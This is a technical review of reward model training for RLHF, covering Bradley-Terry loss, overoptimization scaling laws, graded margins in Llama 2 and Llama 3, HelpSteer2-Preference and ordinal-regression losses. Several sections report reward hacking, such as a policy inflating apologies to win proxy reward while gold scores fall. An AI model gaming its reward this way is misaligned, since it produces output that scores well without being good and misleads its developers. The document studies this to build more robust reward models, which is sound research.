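# Graded, Ranked and Binary Preferences in Reward Model Training

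## Reward models trained on pairs, and how reinforcement learning exploits them

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which estimates how good the response is. Developers of language models use that number to train a second model, the policy, to write responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because the reward model learns from human judgments. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, and it is now one of several training stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant.

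The judgments are usually binary preferences, which record only which of two responses is better. These labels leave out much of what an annotator thinks, and policies often end up producing responses that score well without being good. Researchers and companies have tried several kinds of label that record more, hoping to train reward models that are harder to exploit.

### The training pipeline

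Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, divides RLHF into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. Take the prompt "Why is it colder in winter than in summer?" and suppose the instruction-following model produces four responses:

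- A explains that the Earth's axis tilts, so that in winter the sun stands lower and the days are shorter, and adds that the two hemispheres therefore have opposite seasons.
- B gives the tilt, the low sun and the short days in one correct sentence.
- C gives the same explanation as B in different words.
- D puts the cold down to the Earth being further from the Sun, which is false (in the northern winter it is nearer).

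Annotators, or another language model in their place, compare two of these responses at a time and mark the better one. Developers then take a language model, add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, and train the whole model until the marked responses tend to score higher than the unmarked ones. In the last step, the policy writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring responses more likely. No annotator looks at these new responses, so their scores depend on what the reward model learned from the earlier comparisons.

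### The Bradley-Terry loss

The standard way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B to A's share of their combined strength. Writing the strength as e raised to the reward r gives

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the rewards that make the observed labels most probable, which is the same as minimising the negative log-likelihood, averaged over all pairs:

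loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)).

As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, this is logistic regression on reward differences. Two consequences matter for everything that follows.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model gives A a 73% chance of winning. If A scores 102 and B scores 101, the chance and the loss are the same. Because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and there is no natural zero between good and bad. For some purposes this is harmless. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) argues that a reward model needs only to put responses in the right order, since any rescaling that keeps the order leaves the same response ranked first.

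The loss also has no minimum on data that the reward model orders perfectly. It is 0.313 when the better response's reward is 1 higher than the worse one's, 0.127 when the gap is 2, and 0.0067 when the gap is 5, but it never reaches zero. A model that already orders every training pair correctly can always lower its loss by doubling all its rewards. Disagreement among annotators would prevent this. If three in four prefer A to B, the loss is lowest at a gap of log 3, about 1.1. But Sun and colleagues note that in reward modelling a response is typically compared with only one other response, once. Each pair then has a single label, and only conflicting labels on similar pairs can limit the gap. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes the resulting overly large gaps and predicted probabilities approaching 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry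 training, and adds a penalty that guarantees a finite optimum.

### Reward hacking and how to measure it

In reward hacking, a policy's reward keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure stalls or falls. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had come to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy produced more and more apologies, and the training run collapsed.

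Measuring the effect requires the true reward, but human judgments are too expensive to collect throughout a training run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human annotators with a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher. The researchers held out a tenth of these labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against the proxies. Because the gold model was inexpensive to run, they could score the policy with it throughout the optimisation. The gold score rose at first and later declined, while the proxy score kept rising. Most later work follows this design, although the GPT-3 models used in the study are now dated.

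They plotted the gold score against the distance the policy had moved from its starting point. The measure of distance was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same responses. With d for the square root of that divergence, the gain in gold score followed

- R(d) = d(α − βd) when they picked the best of n samples, and
- R(d) = d(α − β log d) when they used reinforcement learning.

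Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β is the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual precaution, did not measurably raise the gold score reached at a given divergence. It worked much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. If it holds more generally, the penalty limits overoptimization, but any real improvement has to come from a better reward model.

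The same rise and fall occurs in current systems. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the reward model is a language model that reasons before it judges. Between training steps 320 and 460, one policy's rating from its own reward model rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern for rewards based on checking a response against a list of written criteria. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

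*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examined how much more binary labels would help, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest achievable gold gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the range tested. The study did not train a policy, and its gold labels came from a model rather than people, but these results suggest that collecting more pairs of the same kind is an inefficient way to delay reward hacking.

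### Why accuracy on held-out pairs is a weak guide

The easiest test of a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons kept out of training, which is the share of pairs in which it scores the better response higher. A model with high accuracy on this test may still be less accurate during reinforcement learning, for several reasons.

Held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, but after some thousands of updates the policy writes different things, so the reward model's accuracy on those pairs may not carry over. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows this in a toy problem with a two-dimensional action. The reward model was accurate on the initial policy's actions but quickly lost accuracy as the policy changed. The true reward improved and then got worse. Retraining the reward model around the current policy let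 training continue to a near-optimal result.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed which responses gain probability during training and found that some reward errors hurt, some make no difference and some help. An error on a response that already scores below the policy's average is mostly harmless, because training lowers that response's probability anyway. An error can help when, for example, the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one is worth 0.8, and the policy produces the mediocre one far more often. With perfectly correct rewards, the policy first shifts its probability onto the mediocre response and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, the policy moves straight to the best one, even though the error lowers the reward model's accuracy.

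The size of the gaps between rewards also matters, and accuracy does not measure it. Two reward models can order four responses identically, one with rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the other with 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a policy learns slowly from a reward model that gives its responses nearly equal scores, even if the model is accurate, and a good reward model for one policy can be a poor one for another because the spread of scores depends on which responses the policy writes. The order of the rewards is therefore enough for choosing among finished responses but not for reinforcement learning.

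The measured correlations agree with this. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive relation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models each and found correlations below 0.4, some of them negative, even after they adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore harmless errors. *RoboReward* (2026) found a strong positive correlation on simulated robot tasks, but it measured how close the predicted reward came to the simulator's true reward, not how often the predicted order was right.

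### Best-of-N as a halfway test

Best-of-N is a middle ground between scoring fixed pairs and running reinforcement learning. It means sampling N responses from a model, keeping the one the reward model scores highest, and checking how good it is. This puts some pressure on the reward model, since selection favors responses with undeservedly high scores. Best-of-N needs no training, and the pressure is easy to calculate because the KL divergence from the original model is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

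A related test in *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed lists of responses. A reward model gets credit only if it puts the one good response above every worse response on the list. This is harder than judging pairs. On helpfulness, GPT-4o as the judge got 81.5% of the pairs right and 63.9% of the lists.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, examine how well the halfway test predicts performance in sampling and reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, benchmark accuracy correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling. When they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, accuracy separated the poor ones from the rest, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar policies. Policies were much worse, even with some of the most accurate reward models, when the reward model and policy started from different trained models (Llama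 Instruct and Tulu, for example) or learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training. Because they reported the best checkpoint of each run, their results concern peak performance and give little evidence of how much a policy declines afterwards.

Best-of-N can miss errors that training would reveal, because it only selects from responses the original model already produces. In a small worked example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the proxy overrates two rare, bad outputs. As unrestricted optimisation against it intensified, the true reward rose from 0.31 to 0.67, then fell to 0.40. A more restricted search against the same proxy ended at 0.60. Whether real training reaches the rare outputs depends on how long it runs. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on very improbable responses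 have almost no effect for a limited training time.

### What a binary label leaves out

In the example of the four responses about winter, A is slightly better than B, while D is simply wrong. A binary label on A and B still looks identical to one on A and D, because it doesn't record the degree of preference. It also can't record that B and C are equally good, so the annotator must pick one, and the loss then rewards a gap between their scores that reflects no difference in quality. A label on one pair also doesn't show where either response would rank among all four. In principle, disagreement between annotators recovers some of the information about degree, since they split more often on close calls, but with one verdict per pair there is little disagreement to learn from.

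The choice of pairs shown to annotators also matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every rejected response is as bad as D, the reward model may learn coarse distinctions but miss subtle ones such as truthfulness.

The richer labels each put something back:

- A graded comparison adds how much better: A is slightly better than B and much better than D. The loss can use the grade as a margin, an amount by which the better reward should exceed the worse. The usual practice, Lambert writes, is still to throw the grades away and keep only the direction.
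- Quality tiers sort single responses into ordered classes: A is excellent, B and C are adequate, D is wrong.
- A listwise ranking orders three or more responses together, for instance A, B, C, D. One can break it into the six pairs it implies or fit it whole with the Plackett-Luce model, the extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings.
- A tie label records that B and C are equal. Malik and colleagues test for this with prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where a reward model should have no strong preference between "red" and "green".
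- A synthetic negative is a response that someone has spoiled on purpose, say A with "lower" changed to "higher". It needs no human judgment, though a reward model may learn to spot the traces of the editing, which would be a shortcut.

More information in the reward may not always help. Shang and colleagues trained a policy to satisfy two constraints at once. One version of the reward gave half a point for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave one point only when both were satisfied. When one constraint was much easier than the other, the policy trained with half points could get stuck satisfying only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it to satisfy both. These rewards came from fixed rules, not a trained reward model, but a finely graded reward model could give the same partial credit.

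Aouad and colleagues prove a different kind of limit, that the gain in true reward is at most s√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where s is the spread of quality among responses, K the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The proof uses only the number of responses labelled, so the bound also holds for grades or exact scores on those responses. When the dataset is large, well-chosen binary comparisons come within a factor of about √2 of the bound, which would leave little room for richer labels to do better. However, the theory treats the quality of each response as independent of all the others, so nothing learned from one response applies to another, whereas a reward model is useful because it generalizes to responses that were not labelled.

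The empirical question for the ten cases is therefore whether richer supervision makes a reward model more robust and leaves less for reinforcement learning to exploit. The most direct evidence comes from training a policy against the reward model and judging the policy by a gold reward or by people, preferably throughout the run. Best-of-N results are less direct, because best-of-N applies only mild optimisation pressure and its outputs stay close to what the original model writes. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is the least direct. A reward model that does badly on them will probably fail in training too, but one that does well still hasn't been tested against a policy optimised against it.

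## Graded margins in Llama 2 and their removal in Llama 3

Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023, is the best-known system trained on graded comparisons. A year later, annotators for Llama 3 still graded their choices, but Meta had removed the grades from the loss. Later papers on grades continue to use the Llama 2 loss as their baseline.

### The margin loss

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta collected the grades. Annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses from different versions of the model, chose one, and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. They could not declare a tie. Meta gathered 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

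The loss subtracts a margin m, which depends on the grade, from the reward difference:

loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse) − m).

Meta tried two sets of margins. From the highest grade to the lowest, the large margins were 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the small ones were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

Suppose an annotator compares two of the earlier answers about winter and marks A, the full explanation, as significantly better than D, the false one. The reward model already scores A higher by 1. Under the plain Bradley-Terry loss, this pair has a loss of 0.31 and a gradient of size σ(−1) = 0.27. The gradient determines how strongly the next update moves the two scores apart. With a margin of 3, the loss is −log σ(−2) = 2.13 and the gradient is σ(2) = 0.88, more than three times as large, even though the reward model already orders the pair correctly. The gradient falls back to 0.27 only when the gap between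 the scores reaches 4.

The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, even past a margin of 3, and it does not limit the gap on a pair marked slightly better. It does not treat pairs with the lowest grade as ties either, because setting m = 0 gives the ordinary loss, which still falls as the gap grows.

A margin also changes how the gap between two rewards relates to the annotators' votes. Under the plain loss, a three-to-one split in favour of A over B leads to a gap of 1.1, which corresponds to a 75% chance that A wins. If all four annotators mark their choice as significantly better, including the one who chose B, the loss with a margin of 3 is lowest at a gap of about 3.7. That corresponds to a 98% chance, far higher than the votes justify.

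### The ablation

Touvron and colleagues tested the margins on the helpfulness reward model, using held-out comparisons from Meta's annotators. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
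| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

Small margins helped at every grade, most on the clearest pairs. Large margins helped slightly more on the clear pairs but did worse than no margin on the nearly equal ones. The overall gain was half a percentage point or less, and the table has no error bars. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons per batch, so even if this test used all 14 batches, the standard error of an accuracy of 63% would be about 0.4 points. Testing every model on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise, but a second training run could still give a different result.

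Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model. Mistakes on those pairs certainly do the most harm. But the team also found that the share of pairs marked negligibly better or unsure rose sharply from batch to batch, because the improving model more often produced two good responses. As training goes on, more of the pairs a reward model scores are therefore close in quality, and the large margins lowered accuracy on such pairs.

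The ablation also does not show whether the grades caused the gain, because it has no control in which every pair gets the same margin. A uniform margin would also have pushed the scores in each pair further apart, but without adding information about the degree of preference. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, tried something close to this control. They first had GPT-4 sort pairs from a public dialogue dataset into four grades like Meta's. Margins based on these grades raised accuracy on the dataset's test set from 60.8% to 61.7%.

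They then tried a margin that needs no grades, the average reward gap in the current training batch, and applied it only to pairs whose gap was below that average. On the same dataset, accuracy rose from 58.9% to 65.2% for a reward model with 410 million parameters, but only from 71.7% to 72.0% for the largest model, which had 7 billion. A margin can therefore help just by strengthening the training signal on pairs with narrow gaps.

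### What extreme scores could do to a policy

Touvron and colleagues also plotted the reward model's scores and found that margins pushed them towards two peaks, one high and one low, with the large margins having a stronger effect. They recommended work on calibration, because reinforcement learning algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Meta used, can be sensitive to the distribution of rewards. They did not report a comparison of policies trained with and without the margin, so the discussion that follows is based on reasoning rather than measurements.

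The peaks should have mattered little for much of Llama 2's development. Through the fourth version of the chat model, Meta used only rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on its own best-of-N responses, and stretching the scores does not change which response scores highest. Meta then added PPO, which also uses the size of the scores.

A two-peaked reward could cause two problems under PPO. Responses within one peak get similar scores, so a policy that already writes good answers gains little reward by writing better ones. The reward also jumps between the peaks, so if the policy learns a trick that moves bad responses from the low peak to the high one, such as adding an apology, the trick earns as much reward as fixing the answer. However, a wide gap between bad and good answers spreads the scores out, which could speed up early training.

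Larger rewards also weaken the KL penalty, because PPO subtracts a fixed multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. Meta guarded against this by whitening the scores before PPO, or rescaling them to a standard mean and spread. Whitening doesn't change the shape of their distribution, so if half the responses score −5 and half score 5, the scores become −1 and 1 but still form two groups.

Meta checked for reward hacking by comparing its reward models with a more general one trained on open-source preference data. It saw no divergence, which Touvron and colleagues tentatively attribute to the regular model updates. Without a matching run that left out the margin, this result doesn't show whether the margin helped or hurt.

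Besides measuring accuracy, Qin and colleagues ran a best-of-N test with N up to 256. With the smaller of two policies, the win rate peaked at N = 64 for the 410-million-parameter reward model and at N = 8 for the 2.8-billion-parameter one, then levelled off or fell slightly. They chose best-of-N partly because PPO can be unstable, and they trained no policy.

### Llama 3: no margin, but edited responses

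*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains in one sentence that Meta kept the Llama 2 objective but dropped the margin because it saw "diminishing improvements after data scaling". The paper gives no figures for this. Its table of preference data lists the share of each subject, not the number of comparisons, so readers cannot tell how much data made the margin unnecessary.

The explanation is plausible. In a small dataset, grades provide information that the reward model can't get from the winners alone, but in a very large one, how often one kind of answer beats another can also indicate how much better it is. Correct answers beat false ones almost every time, while smooth answers beat slightly clumsy ones only a little more than half the time. Training with the plain loss therefore produces a wide reward gap for false answers and a narrow one for clumsy answers.

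Meta still used the grades to select data. Annotators again chose among four levels, and Meta trained the reward model only on pairs marked significantly better or better. This removed the noisiest labels, including those from annotators who had no real preference. However, the reward model was also not trained on the close pairs that annotators found hardest to judge, and a margin would have had only two grades to distinguish.

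For some prompts, Meta added a third level of quality. After choosing a response, the annotator improved it, either by rewriting it directly or by prompting the model to revise it. This produced the ranking edited > chosen > rejected. In the winter example, an annotator might prefer B, the correct single sentence, to D, and then add the point about the two hemispheres, making B similar to A. The edited and chosen responses differ mainly in what the annotator thought worth improving, so these pairs may restore some of the fine distinctions that the filter removes.

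Meta also began putting each prompt and all its ranked responses into one training row, in random order. It found this more efficient than using separate rows, with no loss of accuracy. It did not publish the share of prompts that had an edited response or the effect of the edits on the reward model.

Llama 3 is also weak evidence of how well a reward model without a margin holds up under reinforcement learning, because Meta did not train the final policy that way. Meta used the reward model to pick the best of 10 to 30 sampled responses for fine-tuning. It then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Meta also tried reinforcement learning with PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing power and performed better. For a version of Llama 3 that handles images, Meta added a penalty on the square of the rewards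 to stop them from drifting, which pulls scores towards zero rather than pushing them apart as a margin does.

### A matched comparison at Nvidia

Grades may stop being useful once there is enough data, or subtracting a margin may be a poor way to use them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of using graded labels on the same prompts and responses. For each pair, three to five annotators rated both responses on a five-point scale, then marked one as slightly better, better or much better. The team averaged the three most similar judgments. They discarded the 10% of pairs where even those three differed widely, and another 22% where the average was near zero. That left 6,766 pairs for training.

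The cleaning mattered because people often disagree about how strongly they prefer one response to another. Agreement was 0.49 for the raw labels and 0.88 for the cleaned ones, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

Wang and colleagues compared the plain loss and the margin loss with a new one, the scaled loss, which multiplies the plain loss by the grade (3 for much better, 2 for better, 1 for slightly better):

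loss = −m log σ(r(better) − r(worse)).

The effect is the same as showing the reward model a "much better" pair three times. The table gives the loss for such a pair at three reward gaps, with the size of the gradient in brackets.

| Reward gap | Plain | Margin of 3 | Scaled by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (badly wrong) | 3.05 (0.95) | 6.00 (1.00) | 9.15 (2.86) |
| 1 (right, narrowly) | 0.31 (0.27) | 2.13 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.81) |
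| 3 (right, clearly) | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.69 (0.50) | 0.15 (0.14) |

With a margin, the gradient can never exceed 1, however wrong the model is, and it stays large long after the pair is in the right order. Scaling the loss instead makes the gradient three times as large for bad mistakes, and the gradient shrinks once the order is right. Scaling also preserves the meaning of the reward gap. If four annotators split three to one and all choose the top grade, the gap that minimizes the loss is still 1.1 with scaling, compared with 3.7 with a margin.

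Wang and colleagues suggest that scaling is also more robust to labelling errors, because annotators make more of them on close pairs, which get the least weight. However, a mistaken "much better" label would count three times as much as a mistake on a close pair.

They trained each reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons and the predecessor of RewardBench 2. For comparison, they also trained a regression model, which learned to predict the helpfulness rating of a single response. The figures are again accuracies in per cent.

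| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |

The margin brought no overall gain. It did worse than the plain loss on Chat-Hard, where the reward model must tell a great answer from a good one, which is consistent with the drop on nearly equal pairs in Llama 2. Scaling the loss gained 1.2 points, and regression did about as well without any comparisons. Combining the two kinds of label worked best. When the regression model was trained further on the comparisons, the plain loss reached 92.7, the margin loss 93.0 and the scaled loss 93.7, and only the scaled loss improved on the starting point.

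These differences are small, and the selection procedure may have inflated some of them. For each loss, the team tried three learning rates, evaluated up to four checkpoints per run on RewardBench, and reported the best score. Data cleaning mattered about as much as the choice of loss. When the team restored the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely and averaged all their verdicts, the best result fell from 93.7 to 92.3. The dataset is much smaller than Meta's, so a benefit from grades here is consistent with Meta's finding that the benefit shrinks as data grows.

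The experiments on trained policies provide less evidence about how the losses compare. Wang and colleagues trained policies with a DPO version of each loss and scored them on Arena Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to difficult user requests. The plain version scored 52.8, the margin version 52.6 and the scaled version 52.9, with uncertainties of almost 3 points either way. All three scored below the starting model's 55.7, although they beat it on two other benchmarks.

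For reinforcement learning, the team used its best reward model, which it had trained with the scaled loss and then improved by extrapolating its weights. The policy scored 58.6 on Arena Hard with PPO and 85.0 with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm. The REINFORCE policy's answers were 27% longer than the original model's, but it did well on a benchmark that corrects for length. PPO with an older reward model, trained on ratings, scored only 49.3, but the two reward models differed in their base models as well as their labels. The team did not run reinforcement learning with a reward model trained with the plain or margin loss, so the comparison cannot show which loss produces a reward model that is harder to exploit.

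### Practice since then

Among the minority of developers who use grades in the loss, some still scale the loss by the grade, sometimes calling the scaling factor a margin. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes INF-ORM, a 2024 reward model for which GPT-4o graded each pair. A much better response got a value of 10, a better one 3 and a slightly better one 1. The paper calls these values margins, but in the loss as it writes it, they multiply the plain loss, as in HelpSteer2-Preference.

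Others have kept the margin but let it adapt during training. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) defends the margin by arguing that a reward model can overfit if it ignores the distance between responses, especially when the labels are noisy.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticizes both margins and scaling for relying on hand-chosen numbers. The annotators' data doesn't show whether "much better" should count three times as much as "slightly better", or ten times. The same objection applies to soft labels, which replace certainty that the chosen response is better with a probability, such as 0.95 for the top grade and 0.65 for the bottom one. None of these losses comes from a model of how people assign grades, and the paper proposes learning the thresholds between grades from the data instead.

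## Learning the distance between grades with ordinal regression

*Beyond Binary Preferences* learns the distances between grades along with the reward model. It uses ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for categories that have an order but no fixed spacing, such as star ratings and survey answers. According to the paper, this raises accuracy and makes the reward model's remaining mistakes much smaller. The smaller mistakes would matter more for reinforcement learning than the higher accuracy, but that result depends on how one measures the size of a mistake.

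### From a reward gap to a grade

The labels run from −3 (the first response is much worse than the second) through 0 (about equal) to 3 (the first is much better). The reward model still gives each response a single score. Call the difference between the two scores s. Six thresholds divide the number line into seven intervals, one for each grade. The model assumes that an annotator perceives s with some random noise added and reports the grade whose interval contains the result. With noise that follows the logistic distribution, this gives

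P(the perceived gap is below a threshold ζ) = σ(ζ − s).

The probability of a grade is the cumulative probability at the upper end of its interval minus the cumulative probability at the lower end. The likelihood loss is the negative log probability of the grade the annotator chose. With two labels and a single threshold at zero, this loss reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss.

Suppose the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and the reward model scores the first response higher by 2.

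| Grade | Interval | Probability | Loss if the annotator chose this grade | Gap at which that loss is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | above 3 | 0.27 | 1.31 | none, falls as the gap grows |
| 2 | 1.5 to 3 | 0.35 | 1.04 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.20 | 1.63 | 1 |
| 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.11 | 2.24 | 0 |
| −1, −2, −3 | below −0.5 | 0.08 in total | 3.07, 3.79, 5.01 | −1, −2.25, none |

The last column shows how the ordinal loss differs from the losses in Llama 2 and HelpSteer2-Preference. If the annotator marked the first response as slightly better, a gap of 2 is too wide, and the next update narrows it towards 1. The plain, margin and scaled losses would all widen it further. Only the top grade sets no upper limit on the gap. Its loss is −log σ(s − 3), which is the Llama 2 loss with a margin of 3, except that the 3 is learned during training.

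The paper also tests an all-threshold loss, which makes no assumption about how annotators produce grades. It checks the gap against every threshold and adds up the penalties:

loss = sum over all thresholds of −log σ(±(s − ζ)),

with a plus sign for thresholds that should lie below the gap and a minus sign for those that should lie above it. If the annotator chose −3 and the gap is 2, the gap is on the wrong side of five thresholds and the loss is 14.1, compared with 5.0 for the likelihood loss. (The formula printed in the paper gives grade 1 the same interval as grade 0, apparently because of an indexing slip.)

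The thresholds can be symmetric around zero, as in the example, or free to differ on the two sides. The paper proves that they must be symmetric if swapping the two responses flips the sign of the grade. It still allows asymmetric thresholds because people may criticise more readily than they praise. But calling the first response much better is the same as calling the second much worse, so a real asymmetry would have to come from annotators treating the first and second positions differently.

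### Why the thresholds need a penalty

Suppose the reward model already places every training pair in the right interval. Doubling all the rewards and thresholds keeps every pair in its interval but makes every observed label more probable. In the example, doubling raises the probability of grade 2 from 0.35 to 0.61, and multiplying by ten instead raises it to 0.99. The loss therefore approaches zero as the scale grows but never reaches a minimum, just as the Bradley-Terry loss does when the model orders every pair correctly.

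To prevent this, the team adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. With λ = 0, the thresholds and rewards of a Llama model trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset both grew throughout training. With λ at 0.1 or 1, both leveled off, and on evaluation pairs, preferred responses scored roughly 0 to 2 and rejected ones −1 to −2.

The penalty restrains the scale of the rewards indirectly, by holding the thresholds in place. For a pair with a middle grade, the best reward gap is halfway between two thresholds, so holding the thresholds in place also holds that gap in place. The penalty would have no effect with purely binary labels, because their only threshold is fixed at zero.

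Training also becomes harder to manage. With λ = 0.1, the thresholds moved in sudden jumps between stable stretches, and the reward predictions were less reliable during the jumps. The team excluded checkpoints from the jumps when selecting its final models.

### Benchmark results by base model

The team trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and on its successor, HelpSteer3. It compared the ordinal losses against methods that use a margin, scaling, or soft labels (a hand-picked probability for each grade). It tested the models on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a benchmark of pairs with subtle differences. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

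| Benchmark and training data | Base model | Margin | Scaled | Soft labels | Likelihood, symmetric | Likelihood, free | All-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, HelpSteer2 | Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| | Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| | Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 | 77.7 | 79.2 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer3 | Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 76.5 | 76.4 |
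| | Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| | Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 | 68.5 | 67.4 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer2 | Llama | 65.7 | 62.1 | 58.8 | 65.1 | 61.6 | 65.8 |
| | Mistral | 60.7 | 63.0 | 53.5 | 64.7 | 58.0 | 60.1 |
| | Zephyr | 62.5 | 60.5 | 62.7 | 63.7 | 57.3 | 61.4 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer3 | Llama | 65.0 | 67.3 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 66.6 | 64.8 |
| | Mistral | 62.0 | 58.4 | 58.3 | 60.1 | 60.8 | 56.5 |
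| | Zephyr | 60.9 | 60.7 | 58.7 | 61.5 | 56.3 | 55.3 |

The symmetric likelihood loss scored highest in seven of the twelve rows. On RewardBench, scaling scored highest with Mistral on both datasets, and soft labels scored highest with Zephyr on HelpSteer2. On RM-Bench, the margin loss scored highest with Mistral on HelpSteer3. The paper reports an average advantage of 2 to 5% for the symmetric loss. Its lead over the best of the hand-set losses, averaged over the six settings, is 1.8 points on RewardBench and 1.0 on RM-Bench.

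Much of the variation probably has nothing to do with grades. The free and symmetric versions differ by only three parameters in a model with billions, yet their scores on RewardBench with Zephyr and HelpSteer3 are 7.9 points apart. The team used a single random seed, so we can't tell how much of such a gap would remain in a second run. It also tuned λ separately for each model and dataset, giving the ordinal losses an extra setting to adjust. On average, the other two ordinal losses did no better than a margin, so learning the thresholds did not reliably help. The main tables also leave out the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so they don't show what any use of grades adds to binary labels.

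### Predicting grades and tolerating noisy ones

Someone who already has an ordinary reward model could try fitting thresholds to its scores. The team tested this with the Llama model and HelpSteer2 by training reward models with the three hand-set losses, freezing them, and fitting six thresholds to their reward gaps using the same likelihood. It then compared predicted and actual grades on 448 test pairs.

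| Training | Average error in grades | Exactly right | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled, thresholds fitted afterwards | 2.67 | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Margin, thresholds fitted afterwards | 2.18 | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft labels, thresholds fitted afterwards | 1.73 | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Symmetric likelihood, thresholds learned jointly | 1.06 | 29.7% | 72.5% |

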